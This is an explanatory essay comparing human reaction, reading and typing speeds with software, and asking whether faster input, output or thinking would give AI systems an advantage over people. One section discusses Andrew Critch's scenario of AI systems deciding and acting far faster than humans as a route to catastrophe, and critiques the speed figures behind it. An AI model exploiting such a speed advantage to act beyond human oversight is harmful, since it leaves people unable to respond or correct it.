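# Human reaction time, typing speed and the advantage of software minds: does faster input and output make an AI better without making it smarter?

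## Human reaction time and the speed of human reading, speaking and typing

Human reaction time is the delay between when a signal begins and when a person starts to respond. It is about 200 milliseconds for a simple signal that the person expects, such as a light that comes on while a finger rests on a button. Psychologists have measured it since the 1850s. Earlier, in 1820, the astronomer Friedrich Bessel set out to correct for the differences between observers who timed the same star crossing a telescope's hairline. People read, speak and type at no more than a few words a second.

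These figures now matter to a debate about artificial intelligence. A program can read a file or send a message without eyes, a mouth or fingers, and several writers conclude that an AI no more intelligent than a person would still beat that person at many tasks. Some critics reply that people are limited by their thinking, so sharper senses and quicker hands would not help. Others reply that the physical world and other people limit how quickly tasks get done, however fast the mind is. All of them rely on a few measurements, most of which psychologists and engineers made for unrelated reasons.

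### Latency and throughput

Speed can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, so reaction time is human latency. Throughput is the amount of input or output per unit of time, such as words per minute for a typist or bytes per second for a cable.

A lorry full of disks has high throughput but also high latency. A lorry that carries 1,000 disks of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour drive delivers 20 petabytes, an average of about 550 gigabytes a second. A gigabit internet line, which is fast for a house, would need about five years to send the same data. But the first byte takes ten hours to arrive by lorry and perhaps 20 milliseconds over the line. The lorry is therefore better for moving a film archive but useless for a phone call. Adding a second lorry would double the throughput without reducing the latency.

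*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) cites an average gap of about 140 milliseconds between keystrokes for professional typists of the typewriter era. That is shorter than the simplest human reaction, so those typists cannot have been reacting to one letter at a time. They read ahead and prepared several strokes at once. Many modern typists press the next key before releasing the last one, which the paper calls rollover. This overlap raises throughput but does not shorten the delay before the first keystroke.

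### Where the 200 milliseconds go

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 to press a mouse button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the 18 milliseconds of delay from the monitor and mouse.

The first part of that time is spent getting the image into the brain. The retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, turns light into electrical pulses, which run down the optic nerve to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. *High‐gamma oscillations precede visual steady‐state responses* cites recordings by Krolak-Salmon and colleagues, who estimated that the signal gets there after about 42 milliseconds. Very little of this is travel along the nerve. *Segregation of short-wavelength-sensitive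 (S) cone signals* reports that in two macaque monkeys a pulse took only 4 or 5 milliseconds to go from the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes meet, to the thalamus. The full trip in a person would take longer, because a human head is larger and the figure leaves out the stretch of nerve between the eye and the chiasm, but even three times as long would leave most of the 42 milliseconds to the retina.

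The signal then travels from the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Krolak-Salmon and colleagues estimate that it arrives there at about 62 milliseconds. The review *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness* gives a range of 55 to 70 milliseconds, and *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* compares studies whose estimates range from about 40 to 63.

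The next stage is harder to time because nobody can identify the instant at which seeing ends and deciding begins. *Non-Decision Time* lists several candidates: the first visual response in the relevant neurons, the moment when those neurons respond differently to a target and a distractor, and the onset of activity tied to movement. It uses the first as a working definition. Scalp recordings provide another marker, a signal that builds up as evidence for a choice accumulates. *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity* reports that this signal starts 150 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, depending on the task. Only the low end of that range can apply to a button press completed within 213 milliseconds.

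The last stages are easier to observe, since electrodes on the skin can detect when a muscle starts to contract. In *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing*, Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau (2019) tested 37 elite table tennis players, 13.5 years old on average, who pressed a button whenever a pattern on a screen began to move. With the faster pattern, muscle activity began 181 milliseconds after the motion started, and the button registered at 232. The muscle therefore took about 50 milliseconds to build up force and push the button down with the finger. Before the muscle could contract, the command had to travel from the motor cortex through the spinal cord to the hand, which takes roughly 20 milliseconds.

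Put end to end, these figures give a rough budget for a press at 232 milliseconds:

- about 42 for the retina and the nerve to the thalamus;
- about 20 more to reach the visual cortex;
- about 120 for recognising the signal, deciding and commanding the hand;
- about 50 for the muscle and the button.

The numbers come from different people looking at different things, so each line of the budget is accurate only to within about 20 milliseconds. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* supports the budget's general shape with measurements from a single group. People who answered an arrow on a screen with a key press showed a response in the visual cortex at 106 to 114 milliseconds and pressed the key at about 265, so more than half of the time came after the cortex had clearly registered the image.

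The stages also overlap. In the table tennis players, the brain's response to the moving pattern peaked at 187 milliseconds, after the muscle had started to respond. This overlap is a problem for timing a stage by subtraction, a method the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced in 1868. Woods and colleagues used a version of it to time how long people took to detect the bull's-eye. They measured how long each person took to press the button in a separate finger-tapping test, subtracted that from the reaction time, and got 131 milliseconds. The method assumes that a stage can be added or removed without changing the others, but later experiments showed that this assumption is often wrong.

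Some kinds of movement can begin in less than 200 milliseconds. In *Done in 65 ms*, Cecala, Kozak and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work in which human arm muscles began to respond less than 100 milliseconds after a visual target appeared. The leading explanation is a short route through the brainstem that mostly bypasses the cortex. This route can start a reach towards a target, but no one has shown that it can choose between options.

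People react faster to sound than to sight, because the ear's signal reaches the brain in about 10 milliseconds. Age has a small effect. Woods and colleagues found that reactions slowed by 0.55 milliseconds a year, or about 25 milliseconds between the ages of 20 and 65. Detection time did not change with age, so they attributed the slowing to movement.

Practice does almost nothing for a reaction this simple. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports no learning effect when people repeated the test, in line with most earlier work. The table tennis players trained 19 hours a week, and their 232 milliseconds is almost exactly the average of Woods's ordinary New Zealanders, but the comparison is unfair to the players because they were watching for a faint movement in a dark room and the New Zealanders for a bold bull's-eye. Other studies do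 find athletes faster than non-athletes on matched tests. In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, 13 people averaged 238 milliseconds unaided, and a well-timed electrical pulse to the muscle shortened their reaction time.

Equipment can matter more than any of this. Woods and colleagues compared large studies of much the same task, whose averages ranged from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and suspect that slow screens, mice and software explain part of the spread. The result also depends on what counts as a response. In *How Can You Best Measure Reaction Times?*, Brenner and Smeets had nine people lift a finger at a tone, then used many different methods to calculate the start of the movement from the same recordings. The medians ranged from 119 to 189 milliseconds, and simulating an ordinary button gave the longest times. Comparisons of a program's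 latency with "human reaction time" should therefore consider whether the human figure includes the mouse's delay.

### Surprise, choice and aim

All of these tests remove most of what makes real reactions slow. The person knows that a signal is coming, knows roughly where and when it will appear, and has only one possible response, so the deciding is mostly done before the trial starts. Even small changes in expectation affect reaction time. In the experiment by Woods and colleagues, the gap between one bull's-eye and the next varied from 1 to 1.8 seconds, and people were 28 milliseconds slower after the shortest gap than after the longest.

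Choice adds far more. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick sat people in front of ten lamps in the early 1950s, with a Morse key under each finger, and lit one lamp at random every five seconds. Response time rose with the number of lamps in play, but less and less steeply. The pattern is clearest in bits. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely things is true, so picking out one of four equally likely things takes two bits, and one of eight takes three. Hick's law says that the average time T to respond to one of n equally likely signals is

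T = b × log₂(n + 1)

where b is a constant for the person and the task, and the extra 1 covers the uncertainty about whether any signal will come at all. A common textbook value for b is 150 milliseconds per bit. With one lamp the law then gives 150 milliseconds, with three lamps 300, and with all ten about 520.

The constant can be read as an information rate, the number of bits per second that a person's correct responses convey about the task. At 150 milliseconds per bit, the rate is just under 7 bits a second, the same order of magnitude as the 10 bits a second that some researchers estimate for human behaviour as a whole.

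The American psychologist Ray Hyman extended the law to signals that are not equally likely, so that it accounts for how surprising a signal is. An event with a one-in-two chance carries one bit of information, and an event with a one-in-64 chance carries six. If the time per bit held steady, reacting to the rarer event would take 750 milliseconds longer. This figure is an extrapolation, because the law describes averages over many trials, but it helps explain why a driver or pilot who is not expecting trouble responds so much later than a volunteer in a laboratory.

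Hick's law holds best when the link between signal and response is arbitrary. People take about the same time to name a familiar object however many objects it could have been, and their eye movements barely slow down as the options multiply. In one experiment, eye movements sped up. The constant also varies a lot. At 150 milliseconds per bit, the formula gives about 350 milliseconds for four choices, but *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* compares two large studies with similar four-choice tests that found averages of 556 and 728 milliseconds. The groups differed in age by only eight years, which cannot account for the 172-millisecond gap. Equipment probably explains some of it.

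Then the hand has to get to the right place. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap a stylus back and forth between two metal plates, and varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. The time depended on the ratio of distance to width. In the form that interface designers now use, Fitts's law is

movement time = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants for the hand or the pointing device. Take a button one centimetre wide and 15 centimetres from the cursor. The ratio gives log₂(16), or 4 bits. With a at 100 milliseconds and b at 150, which are plausible values for a mouse, the movement takes 700 milliseconds. Halving the width of the button adds nearly another 150.

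A person who sees one of seven possible alerts and clicks the matching button needs about 450 milliseconds to choose, by Hick's law, and another 700 to move to the button, by Fitts's law. The total of about 1.15 seconds is more than five times the laboratory reaction time.

### Reading, speaking and typing

For anything longer than a click, human throughput matters more than latency. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives the best estimate of reading speed, pooling 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English silently at an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Fiction is faster because its words are shorter. Both averages are lower than the figures popular writing tends to repeat. Reading aloud averages 183 words per minute, based on 77 studies with 5,965 people. Children, old people and second-language readers are all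 slower.

Ordinary talk is slower than reading aloud. *A Lingering Question Addressed* describes silent reading as almost twice as fast as typical speech, which would put speech at roughly 130 to 150 words per minute. This estimate is indirect and less reliable than the reading figures. Listeners can follow much faster speech, and several studies found good comprehension at up to 275 words per minute, close to the speed of silent reading. Since listening and reading have nearly the same top speed, neither the ear nor the eye seems to be the obvious cause of the limit.

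People type more slowly than they read or speak. Dhakal and colleagues had 168,960 volunteers each copy out 15 English sentences, and found an average of about 52 words per minute, counting any five characters as a word. The fastest tenth typed above 78 and the slowest tenth below 26. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that most people type between 30 and 60 words per minute and that some exceed 120. The volunteers had chosen to visit a typing website, most were young, and 72% had taken a typing course, so the average for all office workers could well be lower. The test also asked them to read and memorise each sentence before typing it, so the speeds don't include time spent working out what to say.

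A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next piece of it. It reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The table converts the human figures to tokens so that they can be compared with a model's.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | Brysbaert, 190 studies for both kinds of text |
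| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | as above |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | Brysbaert, 77 studies |
| Typing, average | 52 | 1.2 | Dhakal and colleagues, 168,960 people |
| Typing, fastest tenth | above 78 | above 1.7 | as above |

People read silently more than four times as fast as they type, and read aloud about three and a half times as fast. Someone at a keyboard is therefore usually limited more by typing than by reading.

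### Sensing, deciding, acting and waiting

Any task, from a button press to a year's work, takes a time that breaks into four parts:

task time = sensing + deciding + acting + waiting

Sensing is taking in information from the world, for example by seeing a signal or reading a report. Acting is affecting the world by moving, speaking or typing. Writers on the subject call sensing input and acting output. Waiting is the time when a person can do nothing further until something else happens, such as a colleague replying or paint drying.

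Suppose someone gets a 300-word email, thinks for 40 seconds and types a 100-word answer. At the average speeds above, reading takes about 76 seconds and typing about 115, so together they take up 191 of the 231 seconds. If the task also requires a reply that arrives an hour later, those 191 seconds are only 5% of the total. Speeding up one part of a task can never save more time than that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Whether this limit defeats the case for fast software depends on which of these two situations is more typical. The calculation is simplified, because people also think while they read and type, and removing one of two overlapping parts saves less than its full length.

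Software replaces the first and third parts with different operations. To read the email, a program requests a file from the operating system, which copies about 2,000 bytes from storage into memory. On a modern solid-state drive, this takes around a tenth of a millisecond. To act, the program can call another program directly and pass it a date, a time and a list of names in an agreed format, whereas a person would have to find the "book meeting" button and move a cursor to it. Hick's and Fitts's laws don't apply, because the program has no lamps to tell apart and no target to hit.

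To act at a distance, a program sends a packet, a small bundle of data with an address on it. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and London is about 5,600 kilometres from New York, so a packet needs at least 28 milliseconds to travel between them. Real cables take a longer route, which adds a few milliseconds. Even so, the packet can arrive before a flash of light has registered in a person's thalamus.

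After copying an email into memory, a language model still has to run a computation over every token to understand it, and another for every token it writes. For such a system, part of what a human would call reading and typing therefore belongs in the deciding term, and the time it takes depends on the model and the hardware.

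## The case that faster input and output is an advantage without extra intelligence

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about large language models, argues that even if AIs never become much more intelligent than people, they could still become much faster, because no law of nature limits a human-level mind to human speed. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay from the robot maker 1X, applies the idea to conversation. An assistant that reacted within 100 milliseconds could open a door for someone walking towards it, or stop talking when a listener's face showed that they wanted to interrupt. Neither seems to need better reasoning than chat models had in mid-2025, but those models took about half a second to start answering.

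Whether faster input and output is an advantage "without extra intelligence" depends on the definition of intelligence. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) adopts a common one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, an agent that gets more done because it types faster is more intelligent, so the claim contradicts itself. The claim makes sense only with a narrower definition, so this section treats two agents as equally intelligent if they would reach the same decision from the same information after the same amount of thinking.

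### Faster parts, faster wiring and faster exchange

A digital mind could be fast in three ways. Its computing elements could be faster, so each step of its thinking takes less time. Signals could travel faster between its parts, and it could exchange information with the outside world faster. An AI could have any of these without the others, but arguments about fast minds often treat them as one thing.

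The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. He notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. He concludes that anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but that helps little when each step depends on the one before.

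Faster signals affect how large a mind can grow as much as how quickly it thinks. Bostrom compares the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at 120 metres a second, with light, which travels at 300 million metres a second. He then asks how large a mind could be if any part had to be able to signal any other and get an answer within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in half that time, so a biological mind would have to fit inside a ball 60 centimetres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic mind could be as big as a dwarf planet.

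Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds barely covers exchange with the outside world. Under an item that also covers reliability and lifespan, he says that millions of extra sensors could increase the flow of data into a machine, but the list includes nothing on typing, speaking or moving. The closest he comes is his item on memory sharing, in which digital minds learn by swapping data files and a billion copies of a program pool what each learned in the past hour. This would need a standard format for storing thoughts, which Bostrom doubts the first whole brain emulations (programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain) would have.

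His best-known passage on speed nevertheless depends on fast input and output. In the passage, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The reading time is right, since a 90,000-word book takes a person 6.3 hours at the average speed for non-fiction, and a ten-thousandth of that is 2.3 seconds. But a paper copy has perhaps 300 pages, and the emulation would have to turn one every 8 milliseconds, so it could read that fast only if it received the book as a file.

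In the same passage, the fast mind watches a friend drop a teacup, which seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. An hour and a quarter is closer, since a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds. The mind uses the time to order a new cup. If the mind were in London and the shop's computer in New York, a message and its reply would take at least 56 milliseconds, which the mind would experience as more than nine minutes. A three-second remark from the friend would seem to last over eight hours. The faster a mind thinks, the more of its time it spends waiting on a slow connection to the world. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book, summarises Bostrom's suggestions for coping with this: the mind could be very small, or it could be virtual.

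Sotala's survey covers similar ground, with more on communication. He divides the advantages of digital minds into better hardware, self-improvement, easier co-operation and freedom from human biases. On hardware, he calculates that a mind only 10% faster than another gains more than a month each year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. This is plausible in a direct race, but much less so if both minds spend most of the year waiting for something.

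Sotala also explains why more processors do not simply make a mind faster. If a fraction f of a task can be split among n processors, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a task is split among a thousand processors, the task runs just under 10 times as fast. Extra processors can still help a mind consider more things at once, which Sotala compares to a larger working memory.

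He observes that people can listen and read only so fast before they stop understanding, whereas digital minds could send one another far more at a time. He thinks more processing power could plausibly raise the human limit too. If so, the limit comes at least partly from how fast people understand words, which better eyes would not improve.

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, estimates that computing is still many orders of magnitude from its physical limits. Communication has almost reached its limit, the speed of light. Cables can still carry more data, but they cannot deliver the first byte much sooner. Today's software therefore already has nearly all the latency advantage over long distances that any future AI could have. The large remaining uncertainty is how fast a digital mind could think.

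### From fast transistors to fast minds

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch based an argument about the dangers of AI on how fast it could think. He had found that people ask for a story of how AI could cause a catastrophe, think of a way to prevent that one, and feel safe again. So he first showed them a slow-motion film, shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. Then he asked them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, so that one year for us would be ten million years for them. To such systems, people would be nearly as still as plants.

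Critch tried this on about 30 people, roughly half of them with the film, and reported that those who watched it spent much longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. This informal impression bears on whether the film is persuasive, not on whether the argument is right. The film also shows far less slowing than Critch's figure of ten million times. Its maker seems to have shot it at 1,300 frames a second for playback at 50, which slows the world 26 times. At ten million times, a person's 200-millisecond reaction would last 23 days.

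The figure of ten million comes from dividing a transistor's billion switches a second by a neuron's hundred or so spikes. Applying that ratio to a mind assumes that one switch does the work of one spike. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for each spike and still gets a mind ten thousand times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a bound on what is physically possible. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand sequential steps.

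*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from early 2024, estimates how fast a language model runs on a real chip, Nvidia's A100. The chip ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but reading from its nearest memory takes around 30 ticks. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, each of which takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A large model does about 200 of these in sequence for every token, which takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks. At that rate it produces 50 tokens a second, about nine times as fast as a person reads and about 40 times as fast as an average typist. This is a real advantage, but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

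The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Any computation has a longest chain of steps that must happen in order and a total amount of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares count only the chain, so their number describes a machine with as much hardware as it could use. The essay describes chips that people were running at the time. In the discussion below it, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated the hardware needed to close the gap. A model the size of GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, and giving each its own multiplying circuit would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. He thought such a machine could run around a million times faster than a brain. One objection was that light would take too long to cross anything that big. Very fast minds may be possible, but the speed of today's transistors is not evidence that they are close or affordable.

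Some people who reject Critch's ten-million-fold figure reply that his argument doesn't need it, because a hundredfold gap would be enough. At 100 times human speed, an AI would have a century of thinking time in each calendar year, and 20 seconds to consider its response in the time a person takes to react to a light. Software already exceeds that ratio for raw text. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a test in which Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, produced 1,500 tokens a second on specialised hardware from the chip company Cerebras, about 280 times the speed of silent reading. But tokens per second is only a loose measure of thinking speed, because a fast model may take many more tokens than a person to reach the same conclusion, or may never reach it.

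I think the hundredfold version is the one to take seriously.

The hundredfold version is much easier to defend, except that Critch describes AIs that both decide and act at the higher speed. Motors, deliveries and other people's replies would not speed up with them.

### The argument at equal thinking speed

The case for faster input and output does not need a fast-thinking AI at all. It applies to one that thinks exactly as fast as a person:

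1. Take two agents that would make the same decision from the same information after the same amount of thinking.
2. Give one of them eyes and hands, and give the other direct access to files, programs and networks.
3. Direct access shortens the sensing and the acting, so the agent that has it finishes sooner, or at worst at the same time.
4. That agent spends the saved time on another attempt, a check, or a fact that the other had no time to look up.
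5. At the deadline its work is better on average, although it was never the better thinker.

An agent with direct access can still wait when waiting is better, so it should do at least as well as an otherwise identical agent without it. The logic seems sound, but the argument's importance depends on how much time direct access saves and how much the extra time improves the agent's work.

### A human mind with direct access to data

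Suppose an emulation of an office worker runs at exactly the speed of her own brain. It has no eyes or fingers. Text reaches it as words, as if it had just read them, and the words it chooses go straight into a file. It can call a program by intending to, as she would intend to click. How much faster would it work than she does?

In the laboratory button-press task, the copy saves roughly 130 of the 232 milliseconds because it has no retina, nerves or muscles. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for recognising and deciding. The copy reacts a little more than twice as fast, and improving its connections further would not make it any faster.

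Email is a better test of office work. The person in the earlier example took 231 seconds to answer a message, and spent only 40 of those thinking. The copy would need more than those 40 seconds, because it still has to understand the message and compose an answer. People follow speech about as fast as print, so her reading speed was probably limited by comprehension rather than by her eyes, and the copy would need most of the 76 seconds she spent reading. Ordinary speech, at perhaps 140 words per minute, shows that people can put sentences together at least that fast, so a 100-word answer would take about 43 seconds. The total is about 159 seconds, a saving of 72 seconds, or a little under a third.

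The same reasoning gives rough figures for other tasks:

| Task | Person | Human-speed copy | What still takes the copy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an expected signal | 0.23 seconds | about 0.1 seconds | recognising, deciding |
| Choose one of seven alerts and click its button | 1.15 seconds | about 0.3 seconds | choosing |
| Type out 100 words that already exist on paper, or on file for the copy | 115 seconds | well under a second | almost nothing |
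| Answer a 300-word email in 100 words | 231 seconds | about 159 seconds | understanding, thinking, composing |
| Read a 90,000-word book | 6.3 hours | nearly 6.3 hours | understanding |
| Work out a proof in one's head | an hour | an hour | thinking |

The copy gains most on tasks where the person had already decided what to do and only had to carry it out by hand, such as moving figures from one program to another, filling in forms, renaming files or clicking through menus. It gains almost nothing on a novel, a proof or a difficult choice between two jobs. It gains little in a conversation with an ordinary person, because the other person talks at the usual speed. The figures for the email and the book would be much lower if the eyes limit reading more than the evidence suggests.

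Direct access may help most by removing small interruptions. Suppose the worker has to check 40 invoices against a database, and finding and opening each record takes her 20 seconds. That adds over 13 minutes of clicking, so on a busy afternoon she might check only five and hope the rest are correct. The copy gets each record immediately. It still compares the figures at her speed, but the clicking no longer discourages it from checking all 40.

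### Turning saved time into better results

Sandberg distinguishes four ways in which speed creates value. More work fits into the same period, as when a faster surgeon operates on more patients. Finishing sooner frees time for something else. A result can arrive while it is still useful, such as a diagnosis made before a disease turns serious. And a result that once took too long to be worth pursuing can become worthwhile, such as a weather forecast that used to take longer to compute than the weather took to arrive. None of these requires better decisions, although the freed time can be used to make them.

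The copy can use its 72 spare seconds on the email to reread its 100-word draft and the most important half of the original message, which together take about 63 seconds. If one draft in ten contains a mistake and rereading catches half of them, the share of its emails sent with a mistake drops from 10% to 5%. Someone who saw only the two sets of emails, sent after the same 231 seconds, might well conclude that the copy thinks more carefully.

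Repeated attempts can do more. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* proposes running ten copies of a fast model and an eleventh to pick the best answer, and estimates that the group would match a model about ten times bigger, though this is a guess. The calculation also depends on two demanding conditions. Someone has to be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one, which is easy for a program with a full set of tests but hard for career advice. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons, which they won't if the model misreads the question every time. The essay warns that redundant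 attempts undermine the method, and suggests training models to make their attempts more varied.

Saved time also helps more than extra workers when steps depend on each other. The reading-group notes on Bostrom's book give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one, because each has to follow a trail from page to page.

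In computer chess, more thinking time makes a program stronger. One participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out that chess programs in 1997 could match the top humans on ordinary home computers, but only with vastly more thinking time than the humans had. The example also counts against the common assumption that software is faster than people, since these programs were slower than the humans.

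Airbags also show how extra speed can be used to make better decisions within a fixed deadline. The controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire. No person could react in time, however intelligent, and a controller that missed the deadline would be useless. According to Sandberg, dedicated electronics could already meet it in the early 1970s. Since then, faster computing has mostly been used to make the decision more sophisticated.

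*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* generalises this with an idea from control theory, the study of how to steer machines, that speed, accuracy and intelligence can substitute for one another. Its example is a robot hand with a high-speed camera that never loses at rock-paper-scissors. The robot sees the human hand taking shape and forms the winning shape just in time, without any insight into its opponent.

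The argument's weakest assumption is that a fast agent will use its option to wait. Sandberg warns that quick decisions may rest on very little data, and that competition can reward speed even when it makes everyone less safe. An agent that could spend its 72 seconds checking an email may send it at once because a rival with the same advantage is about to send theirs.

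## The case that thought, not the senses or muscles, is the human limit

The human-speed copy of the office worker saved less than a third of the time on an email, because most of the job was thinking. In their *Neuron* article *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that thinking also limits the speed of almost everything else people do. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. If they are right, sharper eyes and quicker hands would barely make a person work faster.

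### Counting the bits in behaviour

Zheng and Meister begin with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question rules out half of the possibilities, so 20 questions can pick one thing out of 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the first player could choose from about a million things in the few seconds allowed. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most 10 bits a second. The estimate is rough because people are much more likely to think of an elephant than of most of the other things.

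Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a better calculation. It starts from entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict what someone will do next:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of each possible action a. If every action is equally likely, this is simply the number of bits it takes to pick one out, as with Hick's lamps. The information that the person's behaviour conveys about the task is

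I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A|C) is the unpredictability that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. Suppose a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes. An observer holding the manuscript could predict every letter, so the second term is zero. Whether the typist holds a key down for 91 milliseconds or 92 makes no difference to the text, so it does not count.

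An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If 30 keys were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits and the typist's rate would be about 49 bits a second. But English is far more predictable than that. A reader who has seen "Wednesd" hardly needs the last two letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit, which gives

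2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second.

Typists depend on this predictability. Their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters, although each key is as easy to press as before. This suggests that the fingers alone do not limit typing speed, but typists have also practised common sequences such as "ing" as single movements, and that practice doesn't help with random text. The choice of an expert also matters, since volunteers in the large typing study by Dhakal and colleagues averaged 52 words per minute, or only 4.3 bits a second.

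Blindfolded speedcubing roughly separates taking in information from moving, because competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In January 2023 Tommy Cherry set a world record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent looking at the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Cherry therefore took in the cube at about 65 / 5.5, or 11.8 bits a second.

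The cuber also had to remember what he saw for several seconds, which might have slowed him down. Zheng and Meister looked at memory contests to find out whether a longer wait lowers the rate. In one event, competitors memorise as many random 0s and 1s as they can in five minutes. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits a second. In another, they memorise a shuffled deck of cards and start recalling it five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder looked through the deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits a second, higher than the cuber's despite the much longer wait.

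The full list in the article runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key for one of several signals | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Tapping targets and similar laboratory movements | 10–12 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
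| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a brief display | 30–50 |

Some of these figures are rough. The 13 bits a second for listening and the 39 for speaking describe much the same stream of words. The 13 assumes 160 words a minute and Shannon's 1 bit a character, while the 39 comes from a study that left in much of the redundancy of language. The range for reading implies 336 to 540 words a minute, but Brysbaert's average of 238 for non-fiction would give about 20 bits a second. Zheng and Meister give 7 bits a second for Tetris, but they assume up to 36 possible placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second, which comes to between 16 and 21.

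The highest entry comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits a second. That rate may be too high, because it counts only the time the drawings were on show, and people may have kept working out what they had seen afterwards. The estimates summarized as "ten bits a second" span a factor of ten, but all of them are tiny next to what the senses can take in.

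### Where the limit lies

The figure of a billion comes from the eye. A cone, a cell used for daylight vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light and change its signal about 20 times a second, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits a second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which could send 1.6 billion bits a second in total. The retina compresses this heavily, and the million fibres of the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an older estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. These are all capacities, and an eye looking at an ordinary scene sends less. But even the lowest estimate is a million times more than a typist uses, so the eye is very unlikely to limit the typist.

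It is harder to show that the muscles are not the limit either. Zheng and Meister point out that blindfolded cubers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the bottleneck, they would look briefly and then spend most of their time turning. Information rates for laboratory movements, which involve the whole forearm, are also close to those for memorising, which involves hardly any movement. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both scientists in The Transmitter, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck". He and Zheng conclude that the limit lies between perception and movement.

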